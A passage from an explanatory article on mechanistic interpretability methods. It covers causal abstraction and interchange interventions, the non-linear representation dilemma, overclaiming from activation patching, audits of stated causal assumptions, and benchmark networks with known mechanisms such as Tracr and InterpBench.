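Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that differences between circuits are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. The evidence for this task is good, but they tested connections between whole components and could have missed specialisation inside a component or at particular positions in the text. Their finding answers part of the worry that Méloux's group raised, since many of the explanations from a search may each describe part of the same mechanism. But the 75 circuits can't establish that their shared mechanism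 is the only one that fits.

### Checking a whole algorithm at once

A researcher can also propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out, instead of comparing circuits. In *causal abstraction*, the researcher matches each intermediate value in the algorithm to some part of the network's state. The researcher then performs an *interchange intervention*, replacing matched values in both the algorithm and the network with those from a run on another input, and compares the outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

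For the toy program, the proposed algorithm could be

p = x1 AND x2, then out = p XOR x3.

We first match p to the combined value (a OR b). Suppose the program runs on 0 0 1 and we swap in the value of (a OR b) from a run on 1 1 0. The algorithm now has p = 1 and x3 = 1, so it predicts 0. In the program, (a OR b) becomes 1 while c stays at 1, so the output is also 0. The algorithm and the program agree on all 64 pairs of inputs.

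If we match p to a alone, the original program agrees with the algorithm on only 52 of the 64 pairs. They disagree when the swap should turn p from 1 to 0, because b keeps (a OR b) at 1. The copying program still agrees on all 64 pairs, as long as we overwrite a before line 2 runs. The method can therefore detect where each program stores the value it uses.

When we match p to the combined value, both programs pass perfectly. This is not a problem if the claim is only about the algorithm, since both programs carry it out. But they differ in whether b depends on a, so a researcher may be able to identify the algorithm without identifying every dependence in the program.

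### When the mapping does the work

Matching values is harder in a neural network, because an intermediate value may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping that converts the network's state into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. This mapping is usually linear, such as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

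They proved that a suitable mapping then always exists, whatever the algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input from every other.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's values.
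- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The trick works on the version of the toy program that stores its answers in a lookup table. This version reads the three input bits as a number from 0 to 7 and returns the answer stored there, so it never computes x1 AND x2. But a mapping can compute it from the number. To set p to 1, the mapping replaces the number with 6 or 7, and to set p to 0, it replaces it with a number below 6, keeping the third bit the same in both cases. The table then always returns p XOR x3, so the program appears to use an algorithm that it doesn't. Sutter's theorem also requires the mapping to be reversible, which takes more care, but the principle is much the same.

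Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such mappings could be trained in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the task in which GPT-2 Small chose between Mary and John. The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task alone, so the mapping must have supplied the ability to do it.

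A linear mapping was more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, its score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. In a small network on a different task, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the information had moved or changed form. With non-linear mappings, the difference between layers disappeared.

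The theorem shows only that a mapping exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the mapping from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one test, a non-linear mapping stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mapping being too small, since the network did seem to contain the necessary information. Arbitrary algorithms therefore don't always pass in practice, but the successful mappings were scored on held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough to rule out such algorithms.

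Requiring a linear mapping avoids the immediate problem, but it relies on networks storing the relevant values linearly, and some evidence suggests they don't always. Sutter's group call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled rule for how complicated the mapping may be. A sensible control is to train the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If the mapping scores equally well there, the high score is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

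### A handle on behaviour is not a unique mechanism

Joshi's group make a similar objection to activation patching, using a three-level scheme from causal inference. The lowest level concerns association, such as whether an activation predicts the model's answer. The next concerns intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes the answer. The highest concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened on a particular run if something had been different.

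Patching belongs on the middle level. If patching a set of components makes a model refuse a request, the researcher has found a way to control refusals on the prompts tested, which Joshi and colleagues call a sufficient handle. The result doesn't show that the model needs those components to refuse, or that no others would work as well. Lines 1 and 2 of the toy program are both sufficient handles.

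They also place necessity on the highest level, which seems too strict for a program that always runs the same way. If we knock out a on 1 1 0 and rerun the program, we learn exactly what that run would have produced with a at 0. Their point holds for the broader claim, because one knockout doesn't show what other replacements would do or whether another component could do the same job.

Joshi's group examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers claim more than their methods support. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified. In a typical case, a paper called a patching result "the circuit" for a task. The share fell to 47% when they stopped counting cases that rested only on such conventional wording.

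Language models did the scoring, and seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gap. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. The scoring ignored hedges such as "may encode", so a cautious paper could count as overstating its findings. The study is stronger evidence that papers use loose wording than that their conclusions are false.

Another paper called *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It lists three for activation patching: the chosen components include every route that matters, patching doesn't activate a normally dormant route, and the score measures the behaviour of interest. Makelov's three-value network violates the second, because its patch works through a value that is always 0 in normal runs.

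Their first audit covered ten papers, which they chose deliberately, and one person did the coding:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on these assumptions? | None did; six discussed some assumptions and four stated none |
| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | None had a full test; three had a partial check |
| Does it treat a good score as causal support without separate assumptions? | Five did, three partly did and two did not |

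In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year. Again they found no section on assumptions, but they could hardly have found one without the body of the paper, so this result adds little to the first audit. They judged that 19 or 26 of the papers treated a good score as causal support, depending on how disagreements were settled. They agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

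Researchers can examine an assumption without giving it a separate section. Wang's team tested whether their circuit for the name task was complete and reported a case where it failed badly, and Lin and Liu count that paper as discussing some of its assumptions. Lin and Liu recommend a numbered list of assumptions, with at least one test or stated way of failing for each core assumption and an account of how the conclusions would change if it were wrong. Such a list would still be useful, because it would show readers which assumptions a team had tested and which it had not.

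Méloux's group point out that a researcher who wants only to predict or control a model doesn't need a unique explanation and could accept any that works for that purpose. But two explanations that give the same predictions on the tested inputs may give different predictions on new ones, so even this researcher has reason to look for experiments that distinguish between them.

### Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

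Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know, much as Jonas and Kording used a microprocessor. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by translating a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know which components carry out each step and can check whether the method finds them.

Tracr gives each variable in a compiled network its own place in the residual stream and adds nothing the program doesn't need. A trained model may instead spread a value over many neurons or compute it several times. A method that fails on a compiled network is therefore probably faulty, but one that works there may still fail on a language model.

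InterpBench narrows this gap with a collection of small transformers, each trained with interchange interventions so that chosen components carry out the steps of a known algorithm and the rest have little effect on the output. The weights come from training and look more like those of ordinary models. But ordinary training doesn't confine a mechanism to a few components, so InterpBench's networks may still have less of the redundancy that makes real circuits hard to identify.

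Even knowing the program doesn't always determine which circuit is correct. In the tiny compiled transformer that Miller's group studied, the correct circuit depended on the kind of ablation used.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a third kind of test to check that their method could detect different mechanisms when they existed. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuit search then found circuits that differed in both their connections and their function.

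This makes it less likely that their main result came from a method that can't detect differences. The networks learned their own mechanisms, so they are more realistic than compiled ones, but the group had no source program to check against. Only an earlier perturbation of another kind had shown them that the mechanisms differed.
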